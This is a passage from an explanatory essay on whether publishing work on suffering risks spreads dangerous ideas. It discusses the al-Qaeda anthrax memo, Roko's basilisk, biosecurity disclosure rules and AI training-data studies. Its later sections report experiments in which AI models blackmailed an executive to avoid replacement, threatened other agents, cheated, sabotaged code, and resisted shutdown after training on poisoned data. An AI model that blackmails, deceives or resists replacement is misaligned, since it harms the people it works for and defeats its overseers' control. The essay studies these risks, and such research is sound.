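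Researchers have some ways around the problem. They can use small examples with money at stake, such as the pot, which show how a remedy works but not how likely anyone is to need it. They can also look for mistakes that are bad in almost any scenario. CLR plans to test whether AI models make irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. A company could accept that as a fault without believing in s-risks. For proposals with real drawbacks, such as the exception to the rule about changing values, researchers could show the full scenario to a few of the company's own staff in confidence. The company could then rely on an informed opinion, but outside scientists, donors and prospective recruits would still have to take the danger on trust.

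## Whether publicity gives people dangerous ideas, and whether suppression works

The dispute over openness is partly about how people behave. Supporters of silence expect a public warning to give somebody a dangerous idea, while their critics expect secrecy to fail or to make the idea more famous. Nobody has tested either claim on s-risk research, but two real cases come close: a memo by an al-Qaeda leader and a forum post about a vengeful AI.

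### The al-Qaeda memo

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, about a book he was reading on biological and chemical weapons. Zawahiri admitted that, despite the weapons' danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to ..." by repeatedly voicing concern that they could be made simply from materials that were easy to get. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message at length. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter found it on one of two computers he bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of 2001. The seller said both computers came from Atef's office.

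Zawahiri did not say whose warnings he meant. The most likely candidate is William Cohen, then the US secretary of defense, who appeared on television in November 1997 with a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. In Afghanistan, American forces or journalists reportedly found a photograph of him with the bag. Leitenberg (2009) concludes in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* that "severely overheated" American talk about bioterrorism specifically provoked al-Qaeda's programme.

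But al-Qaeda wanted such weapons before the memo was written. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced its interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (Mowatt-Larssen, 2010) stresses bin Laden's 1998 declaration that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was an Islamic duty. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) mentions that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s.

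The warnings seem to have helped al-Qaeda choose a method, though they did not give it the ambition to kill on a vast scale. Zawahiri was a physician and knew that germs could kill, but the warnings gave him the idea that germs might be a practical weapon for a group like his. This closely resembles Bostrom's attention hazard, in which defenders who discuss their own weaknesses save attackers some of the work of finding them.

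The programme, code-named "Yogurt", started in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, looked for materials in Europe but wrote to Zawahiri that he had obtained neither a dangerous strain of anthrax nor a vaccine and needed more money. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. Ahmed's successor, a former Malaysian army captain named Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree. Sufaat worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it.

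Specialists still disagree about how close al-Qaeda came to a usable weapon. Leitenberg calls its work "incompetent in the extreme" and says it barely got past early speculation. Mowatt-Larssen, who led the American government's investigation of al-Qaeda's weapons after 2001, calls the project sophisticated and emphasises that Zawahiri ran it personally. Harmouch writes that Ahmed and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them. A presidential commission came to a similar view in 2005, though it doubted the reliability of its evidence, and Leitenberg thinks it was mistaken. Ahmed's letters, the best direct evidence available to the public, describe failure, but he wrote them before Sufaat took over. None of these writers says that al-Qaeda had a usable weapon.

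The memo is therefore good evidence that a warning can change what a dangerous group tries to do, but weaker evidence that it can change what the group achieves, since al-Qaeda lacked skill and materials that no television appearance could supply. The warnings were also misleading. The claim that these weapons were easy to make impressed Zawahiri, but his own programme soon found that they were not. A more accurate warning might have interested him less. Someone writing about s-risks could repeat Cohen's mistake by exaggerating how well a threat would work.

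*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts an older case of the same kind, in which Japan started a biological weapons programme because it inferred that the Western powers thought such weapons useful when they publicly renounced them in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. In both cases the source had great authority. Zawahiri was listening to the American government, which he had reason to think knew a lot about weapons. A paper by a small charity would carry much less weight with him, and he would be much less likely to see it.

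Warnings also reach defenders. Harmouch notes that the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed them partly on a failure of imagination, and wants governments to imagine catastrophic terrorism more readily. Leitenberg argues, in effect, that the United States imagined too much. It had authorised $57 billion for biological defence since 2001, while ordinary influenza was killing about 36,000 Americans a year. The memo is evidence of one harm from public warnings, but nobody has a comparable document for attacks that warnings may have prevented.

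### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument about a future AI designed to do as much good as possible. Such an AI could prevent more harm if people built it sooner, so it might adopt a policy of punishing anyone who knew humanity was in danger but did not give all their spare money to help. Roko thought it would particularly target people who had considered this possibility, since the threat could influence only them. Reading the argument was therefore supposed to put the reader at risk. People called it Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

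One obvious objection is that punishing someone cannot change what they did. Roko's answer drew on a debate in decision theory. Suppose a player faces an exact copy of herself in a game. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Under the standard theory, she should defect, because defecting pays more whatever the copy does. But the copy will do whatever she does, so in practice she is choosing between $10 and $1.

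Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had proposed a theory under which two players in such cases should cooperate, even without communicating, as long as each knows how the other reasons. Roko applied this idea across time. If a person today could predict exactly what a future AI would do, the AI's policy could influence that person before the AI existed, and the AI would then have a reason to follow through.

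Roko offered this as a reason *not* to build the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had in mind. Later accounts often reversed his point and presented the argument as an appeal for donations.

Most people who replied on LessWrong rejected the argument. Once the AI existed, punishing people would use up resources and gain it nothing. The newer decision theories avoid this problem only if each side knows a great deal about how the other reasons, and nobody knows that much about a machine that no one has designed. An AI that wanted to frighten people into helping would do best if they believed its threat and it never carried the threat out, so they have little reason to believe it. Finally, anyone can adopt a policy of ignoring such threats. In the payoff model described earlier, the chance that this person will concede is zero, so a threatener who follows through can only lose.

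Yudkowsky did not accept the argument either, but it made him furious. In a public comment, partly in capital letters, he called Roko an idiot. He wrote that the only thing that could give superintelligences a motive to blackmail you was thinking about them in enough detail. He also wanted to protect readers from nightmares, which Roko said one person at Yudkowsky's institute was already having. Yudkowsky deleted the post and the discussion below it, and banned the subject from the site.

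The ban lasted about five years and made the idea famous. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the story to RationalWiki, a website that criticises pseudoscience. The editor inferred from Yudkowsky's comment that LessWrong's members believed the argument. They could do little to correct this on their own site, so RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for several years. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and *Slate* published an article about it titled "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, a post announcing the end of the ban on LessWrong, attributes much of the mythology around the idea to the site's own moderation policy.

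Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit in 2014 that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko because he was shocked that someone who believed they had found an idea that would get its readers tortured had promptly posted it on the internet. He regretted not making clear that he thought Roko was wrong. He had worried that somebody might find a version of the argument that worked, and he saw no reason to let people read about it because he thought no version could benefit anyone.

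He regretted how he handled the post more than the principle behind deleting it. He still thought people should not spread possible information hazards. He also thought experts should avoid publicly explaining why a dangerous idea fails, in case the explanation helps someone fix it.

That rule worked badly on LessWrong, where the ban hid users' good answers to Roko along with his argument. People who came across the idea on other websites could easily miss the best reasons not to worry about it. As far as anyone knows, the harm was limited to some distress, including a similar fear that the founder of the Zizian group later described. But if the argument had been sound, the ban would have exposed far more people to it than the original post did.

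### Deleting a post and never publishing one

Many people had already read the basilisk post when the most prominent person on the site publicly denounced and deleted it, so everyone learned that there was something worth looking for.

Deleting a post can increase its expected readership even when a public row over the deletion is unlikely, because a row could attract far more readers than the post would otherwise get. As an invented example, suppose that 2,000 more people will read a post if a moderator leaves it alone, and that a row over deleting it would attract a million. If nobody reads the deleted post unless there is a row, deletion reduces the expected readership only when the chance of a row is below 0.2% (2,000 divided by a million).

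A draft that only five colleagues have read is much easier to keep quiet than a post that has already started an argument. If the draft is never published, readers do not notice that it is missing, no author complains about censorship, and journalists have no story. It could still leak, and a label saying it was too dangerous to publish would make it more attractive.

We also cannot learn from the basilisk how often suppression fails, because of a selection effect in which successful suppression rarely gets noticed. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* suggested that censorship might work 99% of the time and that people hear only about the other 1%. The commenter said that Reddit's moderators can remove a comment without its author noticing, and that software on one of the site's large technology forums had removed every post about the carmaker Tesla for over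 a year before anyone realised. Another commenter doubted that active users could be fooled for long. These accounts are anecdotal.

Most restraint in s-risk research has been quiet. CLR's researchers left work unpublished or sent it to a limited group. The 2022 footnote told the public that hidden work existed, which carries some risk of attracting attention, but it gave curious readers no particular idea to search for. The basilisk is therefore a poor argument against CLR's usual practice, but a better one against asking someone to take down a post that is already public, as Faville asked Woods to do. Faville was polite, however, and had no power to delete the post.

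### How biosecurity handles the problem

Biologists have argued about dangerous research for much longer. In 1974 scientists called for a voluntary pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA. The experiments resumed under strict guidelines after a conference at Asilomar, California. More recently, Lewis and colleagues made three proposals for managing hazardous information.

Lewis and colleagues first propose anticipating the hazard before doing the work. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had modified a deadly bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. An American advisory board later recommended that he and another team with a similar result not publish their papers, but by then the basic finding was public. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy can be worse than openness, because a row over publication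 draws attention to the information, shows attackers which methods experts fear, and rewards scientists who want notoriety. An attempt at suppression on LessWrong in 2010 had also drawn attention to the idea it was meant to hide.

The second is to consider how much the information would help good and bad actors. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle with several missing pieces. The most hazardous piece to publish is the one an attacker would find hardest to discover alone. A finding that adds little to widely available information is much less dangerous.

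They also propose releasing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. This can include options between full publication and total secrecy. For example, scientists can check who is asking for sensitive data, or publish a discovery without pointing out how someone might misuse it.

One of their cases is a warning about too much secrecy. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence from anyone who might use it as a weapon, which also limited the number of laboratories that could check the claim or develop a treatment. Other laboratories eventually received samples and found, later than they would have without the secrecy, that the toxin was less distinctive than the original team had thought and that an existing antitoxin worked.

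The research organisation RAND has turned advice of this kind into a procedure. Under *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), which RAND's Meselson Center developed for its own work, researchers complete a short form when they propose a project. They describe any hazardous information the project might produce, who could misuse it, how bad the harm could be and what benefits would be lost by withholding it. A researcher who expects no hazard can stop after the first question. If the project goes ahead, the team completes a longer form within eight weeks or by the project's midpoint, whichever comes first. The team then goes through both forms again before publishing.

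The team scores the likelihood and the impact of misuse, each from 1 to 5. A grid converts the two scores into one of four levels, from no risk to critical risk. In RAND's example, a project scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact, so the team can finish it and publish the results, but not the methods or the sensitive data. The center's leaders make the final decision and can ask a panel of inside and outside experts for a second opinion.

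Filling in forms does not guarantee good judgment. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* gets the history of al-Qaeda's programme partly wrong. It dates the programme's start to 2001, but Zawahiri's memo is from 1999. It also treats published research as the programme's blueprint. Zawahiri did collect scientific papers, but they did not solve his main problem, getting hold of a dangerous strain.

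Some people who work on biosecurity within effective altruism complain that their field is already too secretive. Senior figures disagree about what is hazardous, and they have little time for the private conversations that are newcomers' only way to learn their reasoning. One researcher described a "gospel" of a few approved projects that junior people fixate on because they seem safe to discuss. A sympathetic professor at a leading university could not understand how the field expected to solve a problem whose nature its members could not discuss.

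Secrecy also makes some policies hard to defend. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each, and they last only about five years. A government would want to know which kind of pandemic justified that expense, but cautious researchers prefer not to describe it.

In response to these complaints, a person who ran a biosecurity grants programme said that fear of misuse was one of many reasons for the field's opacity. Speaking only for their own organisation, the grantmaker said other obstacles included the time it takes to share information and worries about donors and public relations. The grantmaker thought these would generally be easier to overcome than the problem of hazardous information. At CLR, too, ordinary delay probably explains much of the unpublished work.

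### What carries over to suffering risks

Biosecurity's advice about timing applies well to s-risks. Before starting a project, researchers can ask whether it might produce something hazardous, and they can show a draft to a few colleagues before posting it. Once an idea is public, a worried moderator should usually leave it alone, or at least avoid drawing attention to it.

RAND's example also shows that an organisation can publish its rules without publishing anything dangerous. Anyone can read the Meselson Center's questions, scores and possible outcomes. CLR could publish its own rules, which would at least tell newcomers what they can discuss and who decides.

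Publishing a result without its methods is much harder when the result is a threat, because a threat is a general idea and even a summary reveals most of it. Partial publication could work better for experiments on AI systems. For example, a researcher who found a way to train a model to be spiteful could report the result and keep the training data private.

Claims about pathogens are easier to test than claims about s-risks. Other laboratories could settle the dispute over the botulinum toxin once they had samples, but nobody can safely test by experiment whether a future AI would carry out a threat of astronomical suffering. People can check such a claim only by arguing about it, as LessWrong's users did with Roko's, so secrecy may harm the quality of s-risk research more than it harms biology's. Private reviewers can check some claims, but they may share the author's assumptions.

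Al-Qaeda got the idea of using anthrax from public warnings but failed at the harder parts. For someone who wanted to threaten suffering on a cosmic scale, the hardest part would be acquiring the power to carry out the threat, so publishing the general idea would remove only a small obstacle.

RAND's scoring grid would be least useful for s-risks. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* warns that the grid works worst for unlikely but very severe events, because it can put probabilities of 0.01% and 1% in the same category, although the expected damage differs by a factor of 100 if the harm is the same. RAND recommends supplementing the grid in such cases with a direct estimate of expected harm. S-risk researchers would have to make that estimate without any record of past attacks, whereas biologists at least know of a few attempts and why they failed.

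## Whether text about threats changes how AI systems behave

S-risk researchers worry about AI readers as well as human ones. Companies train language models on large amounts of text, much of it from the public internet, so an essay about threats may end up in a model's training data. The model might learn a new *tactic* from the essay. It might also learn a *role*, because training on many descriptions of AI systems that deceive and threaten people could lead it to predict that an AI will behave that way and to act accordingly. GreaterWrong's *Alignment Pretraining*, a page that collects forum posts on the subject, mentions both possibilities. It says that a model trained on text about AI systems taking over the world may be more likely to adopt such a persona, and that it also "doesn't need to invent these strategies for itself".

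Researchers could keep a new tactic out of training data by not publishing the few papers that describe it. But they could do little to keep out the role of the malicious machine, because novels, films and news reports have described such machines for decades.

### Learning a tactic

The best-known evidence on AI and extortion comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), for which researchers tested 16 models from several developers in simulated offices. Each model played "Alex", an AI that could read and send a fictional company's email. From the messages, it learned that an executive called Kyle was about to replace it and was having an affair. In the main version, Alex also had instructions to serve American interests, and the replacement system had the opposite aims. Nobody told the model to blackmail anyone. The researchers ran each model 100 times and counted how often it tried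 to use the affair to avoid being replaced. They then repeated the test with no assigned goal and a replacement that shared Alex's priorities.

| Model | Blackmail rate, replacement with opposite goals | Blackmail rate, replacement with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% |
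| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

These rates do not estimate how often the models would blackmail people in ordinary use, because the researchers kept rewording the scenario to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave and closed off the honest alternatives, for example by implying that Kyle's colleagues had already failed to change his mind. Anthropic knew of no real case at the time. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who explained that the exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral enough to land with people" and to make the risk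 salient to them. CLR had worried in 2022 that raising the salience of s-risks might do harm, whereas Anthropic deliberately raised the salience of AI blackmail to get people to prevent it.

In a control version of the experiments, the researchers left the affair in the emails but removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals, and no model blackmailed Kyle. GPT-4.1 blackmailed him 80% of the time in one version of the test and almost never in another. It knew as much about blackmail in both, so its knowledge cannot explain the difference. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%.

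Models also differ in how readily they threaten one another. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports tests of coercion between AI agents in which 54% of transcripts contained a conditional threat, but the rate ranged from 0% to nearly 100% across models. Two Claude models made such threats in under 1% of their transcripts, although each used a tool to punish the other agent in about a quarter of its transcripts. All these models were presumably trained on a great deal of text about threats, so the differences between them more likely come from how their developers trained them to behave.

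Removing text about a skill from a model's training data may not remove much of the skill. If a company filtered out material about cyberattacks, the filter might miss some of it, and the model could also work out a good deal from ordinary material about programming. The general idea of extortion is much simpler than hacking, and it appears in crime novels, history books and the news. Models well short of the superintelligence Woods had in mind already understand it without help.

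Unfamiliar technical ideas are different. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Clifton and their colleagues suspected that language models understand surrogate goals poorly, since few people have written about them. They built 101 scenarios to test whether a model would respond to a threat against the surrogate exactly as it would to an ordinary threat. Explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked much better, and so did splitting the task into steps, in which the model detected a threat against the surrogate, translated it into the ordinary equivalent and then responded to that. They trained GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and a current one might need less help. Still, a model could plausibly learn a rare and unintuitive idea from a published paper and nowhere else. The same might be true of a new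 method for making threats credible, so the case for withholding original technical results applies to AI readers as well as human ones.

### Learning a role

In March 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at DeepMind who writes as TurnTrout, published the best-known version of the worry about roles. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) suggested that text about badly behaved AI could make AI behave badly. Turner called this idea "pretty hypothetical" in an interview for Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

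The proposed mechanism depends on how developers train a model. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict how a text continues. Given a prompt beginning "You are an AI assistant", it predicts what such an assistant would do, perhaps based on all the AI characters in its training text. In *post-training*, the developer trains it to behave in a particular way, for instance by rewarding helpful and honest answers. Self-fulfilling misalignment would be a serious problem if the model learned in pretraining to predict bad AI behavior and post-training didn't correct this.

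Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, carried out the first controlled test. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Each model read about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The four main versions differed only in what they read about AI:

- The baseline model read ordinary web text.
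- The filtered model read the same kind of text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. The blocklist caught about 9% of the pretraining documents.
- The negative-text model read the ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of computer-generated documents in which an AI behaves badly.
- The positive-text model read the ordinary text plus a similar amount in which an AI behaves well.

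The generated documents imitated research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film summaries. In many of the positive ones, the AI considered doing something harmful and decided against it.

Tice and colleagues scored the models on 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make the new system faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The bad answer always offers the AI some advantage, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. A model's misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which it picks the bad answer, averaged over eight ways of presenting each question. For 2,671 questions, the added documents described AI systems in similar situations, averaging nearly 2,800 negative documents per question. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents,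 so they tested whether any effect would spread beyond the situations described in the documents.

| What the model read about AI | Misalignment on matched questions | Misalignment on textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Negative text added | 51% | 40% |
| Positive text added | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model's results are the best evidence that existing text about AI does harm. The model scored 14 percentage points lower than the baseline on the matched questions and 18 points lower on the others. But the filter removed fiction, journalism and safety research together, so this result doesn't show how much the researchers' own warnings contributed.

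Adding negative text raised the score by six points on questions that closely resembled thousands of the documents, but did not raise it on the rest. Random guessing would score 50% on two-choice questions, so the negative text moved the model from slightly better than chance to about chance. Positive text had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, on about two million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the positive-text model chose the bad answer 9% of the time, against 34% for the baseline, so the benefit of good text survived post-training. The negative-text model, however, ended up less misaligned than the baseline. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train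 out of a model that has seen plenty of it early on.

Timing complicates this reassuring result. When Tice and colleagues added the synthetic text only near the end of pretraining, it had a larger effect on the models, and some of the harm from negative text persisted through post-training. Developers often save higher-quality text for this late stage, sometimes called *midtraining*. Authors can't control when developers train a model on an essay, but a careful research paper might be more likely than a forum comment to be used at this stage.

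The study has other limits. The models chose between two written answers, which is very different from acting in the world, and they were too weak for realistic tasks. Tice and colleagues could afford to train each version only once. They also did not use reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, in which a model practises tasks such as mathematics and coding and the developer rewards success. Leading companies now rely heavily on this method.

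### What later training changes

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* supplied part of the missing test. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's positive documents, another on the same number of negative ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

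On Tice's own questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller and all three scored much better. The order did not hold on tests that looked less like the documents. In conversations, the positive and negative models mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set. On tasks where the models acted as agents, their scores did not differ significantly on average.

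One of the conversation tests was a version of the blackmail scenario. The positive-text model behaved best, but the negative-text model also did substantially better than the copy with no extra documents. If reading about misbehaving AI simply taught models to misbehave, the negative-text model should have done worse than that copy. OpenAI's researchers think that both kinds of document may make alignment more salient to a model, which could help it learn good behaviour later, but they do not regard this as settled. The models might also have become better at noticing that they were being tested, or 340 million tokens of documents might have been too few to have a lasting effect.

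The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted something like this. Critics had warned that publishing *AI 2027*, its detailed story about AI systems escaping human control, might help the story come true. The group's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written before Tice's study, argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, acts like the assistant its developers trained it to be, even though the internet is full of stories about murderous robots. It also seems to care about animal welfare as its developers do, unlike most people writing online. The group expected post-training to matter even more as companies devoted more of their computing power to it.

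In an Anthropic experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a model on fake documents claiming that Claude often cheats on its tasks, and the model cheated more. Further training aimed at the model's behaviour mostly removed the tendency. The AI Futures Project pointed out that Hu and colleagues had added the documents after pretraining, which makes them far more influential than a few pages among the trillions of words in the pretraining data.

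Tice's result for negative text supports the AI Futures Project's position, but the result for positive text does not, because the effect of positive text persisted after the same post-training. A reader of the group's post also objected that post-training cannot cover every situation, and that a model in an unfamiliar one may fall back on the characters it learned about in pretraining.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic considered three explanations for why Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail in a test. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, other training might have had side effects, or the safety training might have had gaps. They concluded that gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, but in the blackmail test the model had to act on its own using email. They think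 the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. In a related test involving sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if its good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character.

The researchers' attempts to fix the misbehaviour also suggest that expectations matter. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar situations, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the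 stories were not about blackmail. In separate runs, improvements from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

Anthropic was more definite in public about where the behaviour came from. Euronews (2026) quotes its statement blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", while Kutasov and colleagues say only that the model *most likely* learned its expectations from science fiction. They did not trace the blackmail to particular texts, and the success of good stories does not prove that bad stories caused the problem. If the diagnosis is right, though, famous fiction is a much more likely cause than technical papers that few people have read.

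The fix seems to have worked on the original problem. *From 8B to Frontier* describes an outside test of 22 models in simulated blackmail, espionage and murder. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three newer Claude models misbehaved at most 1% of the time, even after the testers told them that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 still committed the simulated murder in every trial of at least one condition. The newer Claude models surely retain information about blackmail, so their developers changed the models' behavior without having to remove that information.

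Good scores on well-known tests can mislead, however. Anthropic published its scenario before the newest models were trained, so they may recognise it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers made GPT-4o misbehave by training it on insecure computer code, then trained it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model passed the standard tests almost perfectly but still gave bad answers to two of eight questions when the prompt resembled the original coding data. Other misbehaviour also continued after models stopped blackmailing in Anthropic's scenario. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of leading models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

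### Text about extortion and mass suffering

No published experiment seems to have tested whether text about extortion or mass suffering makes a model more likely to threaten anyone. Tice's documents cover deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour. OpenAI's version of the blackmail test comes closest, since it measured blackmail after training on stories of AI misbehaviour, and it found no harm. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) is closer in subject matter, but it is about animals, not threats. The Oesterheld and Clifton study examined how a model responds to threats, not whether reading about threats leads a model to make them.

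The amount of s-risk writing gives some idea of how much it could matter. If each of CLR's 140 public outputs ran to 10,000 words, they would total roughly 1.8 million tokens, and this is a generous estimate because many are short forum posts. Tice and colleagues used about 3,000 times as much negative text to produce a six-point rise that disappeared on unfamiliar questions. This is consistent with the AI Futures Project's view that one more story is "a drop in the ocean".

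The comparison could be too reassuring for a rare subject. Millions of pages describe killer robots, but very few discuss AI systems that threaten to cause suffering as a bargaining tactic, so a handful of papers might make up much of a model's training data on the subject. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of documents could influence a model regardless of how much other data it is trained on. If so, a small literature would matter more than its share of the total suggests. But the ban on Roko's basilisk led to years of articles and jokes about a vengeful AI, and a model's training data will include many more of those than papers on bargaining theory.

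Post-training might also fail in s-risk scenarios because they are unfamiliar. Companies today have little reason to train a model for negotiations between superintelligent systems that control vast resources. *Alignment midtraining for animals* relays a concern that the problem could get worse once models think of themselves as superhuman, because the text they have read about superhuman AI is far more negative. But by then a system would also have gone through an enormous amount of reinforcement learning, which had more influence than documents did in OpenAI's tests. There is no good evidence yet about which would affect such a system more.

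Style may matter as well as subject. Tice's documents and Anthropic's stories show an AI making a choice, and often give its reasons. Most s-risk papers analyse incentives and contain no AI character for a model to imitate. A paper predicting that advanced AI *will* resort to extortion is closer to describing a role, and a story told from the extortionist's point of view is closer still. The AI Futures Project mentions an expert who worried most about documents that name a specific model, because a later model might identify with it. Authors can easily avoid naming specific models, and they can describe how an AI might decline to make a threat.

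A company could test much of this fairly cheaply. It could train separate copies of one pretrained model on analyses of extortion, discussions of remedies or unrelated papers, give every copy the same post-training, and then see which copies make threats in disputes over money. OpenAI's and Anthropic's studies show that researchers can add documents without pretraining a model from scratch, and the experiment would need no descriptions of astronomical suffering. Until someone runs it, fear of teaching AI a malicious role is a weak reason to withhold a general paper about threats, because existing results suggest that the effect would be tiny and differ on its direction.

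### Withholding, filtering and marking

Withholding a paper keeps it from both people and AI systems, so it is the most complete way to stop a new tactic from spreading. But it does very little to prevent AI from learning a bad role, because all the fiction about evil machines stays in the training data. It also deprives human readers of the paper.

Developers can instead filter what they train on. People could then read and criticise a paper that models never see during training. The AI Futures Project prefers this approach to asking the world to stop discussing AI alignment. Filtering also seems to reduce ability only slightly. After post-training, Tice's filtered model averaged 48% on seven ability tests, against 49% for the baseline. Filtering may leave much of a broad skill intact if a model can learn it from related text. It can work better on narrow subjects, and Tice and colleagues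 cite earlier work in which strict filtering left models with very little knowledge of particular technical topics. A finding about how to make threats credible might be narrow enough to filter out effectively. Anthropic has also studied a way to confine hazardous knowledge to separate modules of a model, which a developer can switch off for most users and leave on for trusted ones.

A filter that looks for dangerous topics will miss harmful text on other topics. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, generated 6,575 sets of ordinary-looking training examples that gave a model some unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read samples of the data could pick out a resulting behaviour 63% of the time, against 50% by chance. The paper also mentions a real case in which a dataset about business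 skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. These were examples for post-training, which affects a model more directly than web pages do. Even so, they show that text need not be about threats to make a model threaten people, so an author who withholds an essay because of its subject may misjudge its effect.

Adding good text has worked better than removing bad text for changing a model's expectations. In Tice's study, adding good text cut misalignment on the matched questions to 9%, while filtering cut it only to 31%. Doing both worked about as well as adding good text alone. The positive documents showed an AI facing temptation and refusing, whereas a filtered model may never have read about an AI being tempted. DiGiovanni's proposal to add material on safe Pareto improvements to training data fits this result, though OpenAI's study suggests the benefit may not extend to realistic situations.

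Authors who don't want to rely on a developer's judgment can mark their work for exclusion from training data. A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* urged owners of websites that discuss misalignment to block the programs that collect training data, but admitted that no method is foolproof. A site can publish instructions for those programs not to collect its pages, or require readers to log in. An author can also put a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, into a document so that developers can find the document and remove it from their training data.

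Instructions and canary strings work only if developers cooperate, and a copy or summary on another site may lack the marker. They also don't keep the text from a model that has finished training. An AI agent that searches the web can read a marked page much as a person can, and someone planning extortion could paste the text into a prompt. A login requirement would prevent some of this, but it would also keep out some human readers.

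Marking papers can also draw attention to them. If s-risk researchers put canary strings only on their most worrying papers, anyone could find those papers by searching for the string. Researchers could avoid this by marking everything they publish, but developers would then also discard the papers on remedies, which researchers most want models to learn from.

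## What restraint cost in recruitment, scrutiny and credibility

Researchers who promote their subject cautiously may attract fewer people to it. If they keep their papers private, fewer people can find the mistakes, and outsiders may doubt work they cannot read. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had all of these problems to some degree, but restraint may not have been the only cause. CLR was also short of money and staff in the same years, and few people would want to study astronomical suffering even if it were widely known.

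### Recruitment

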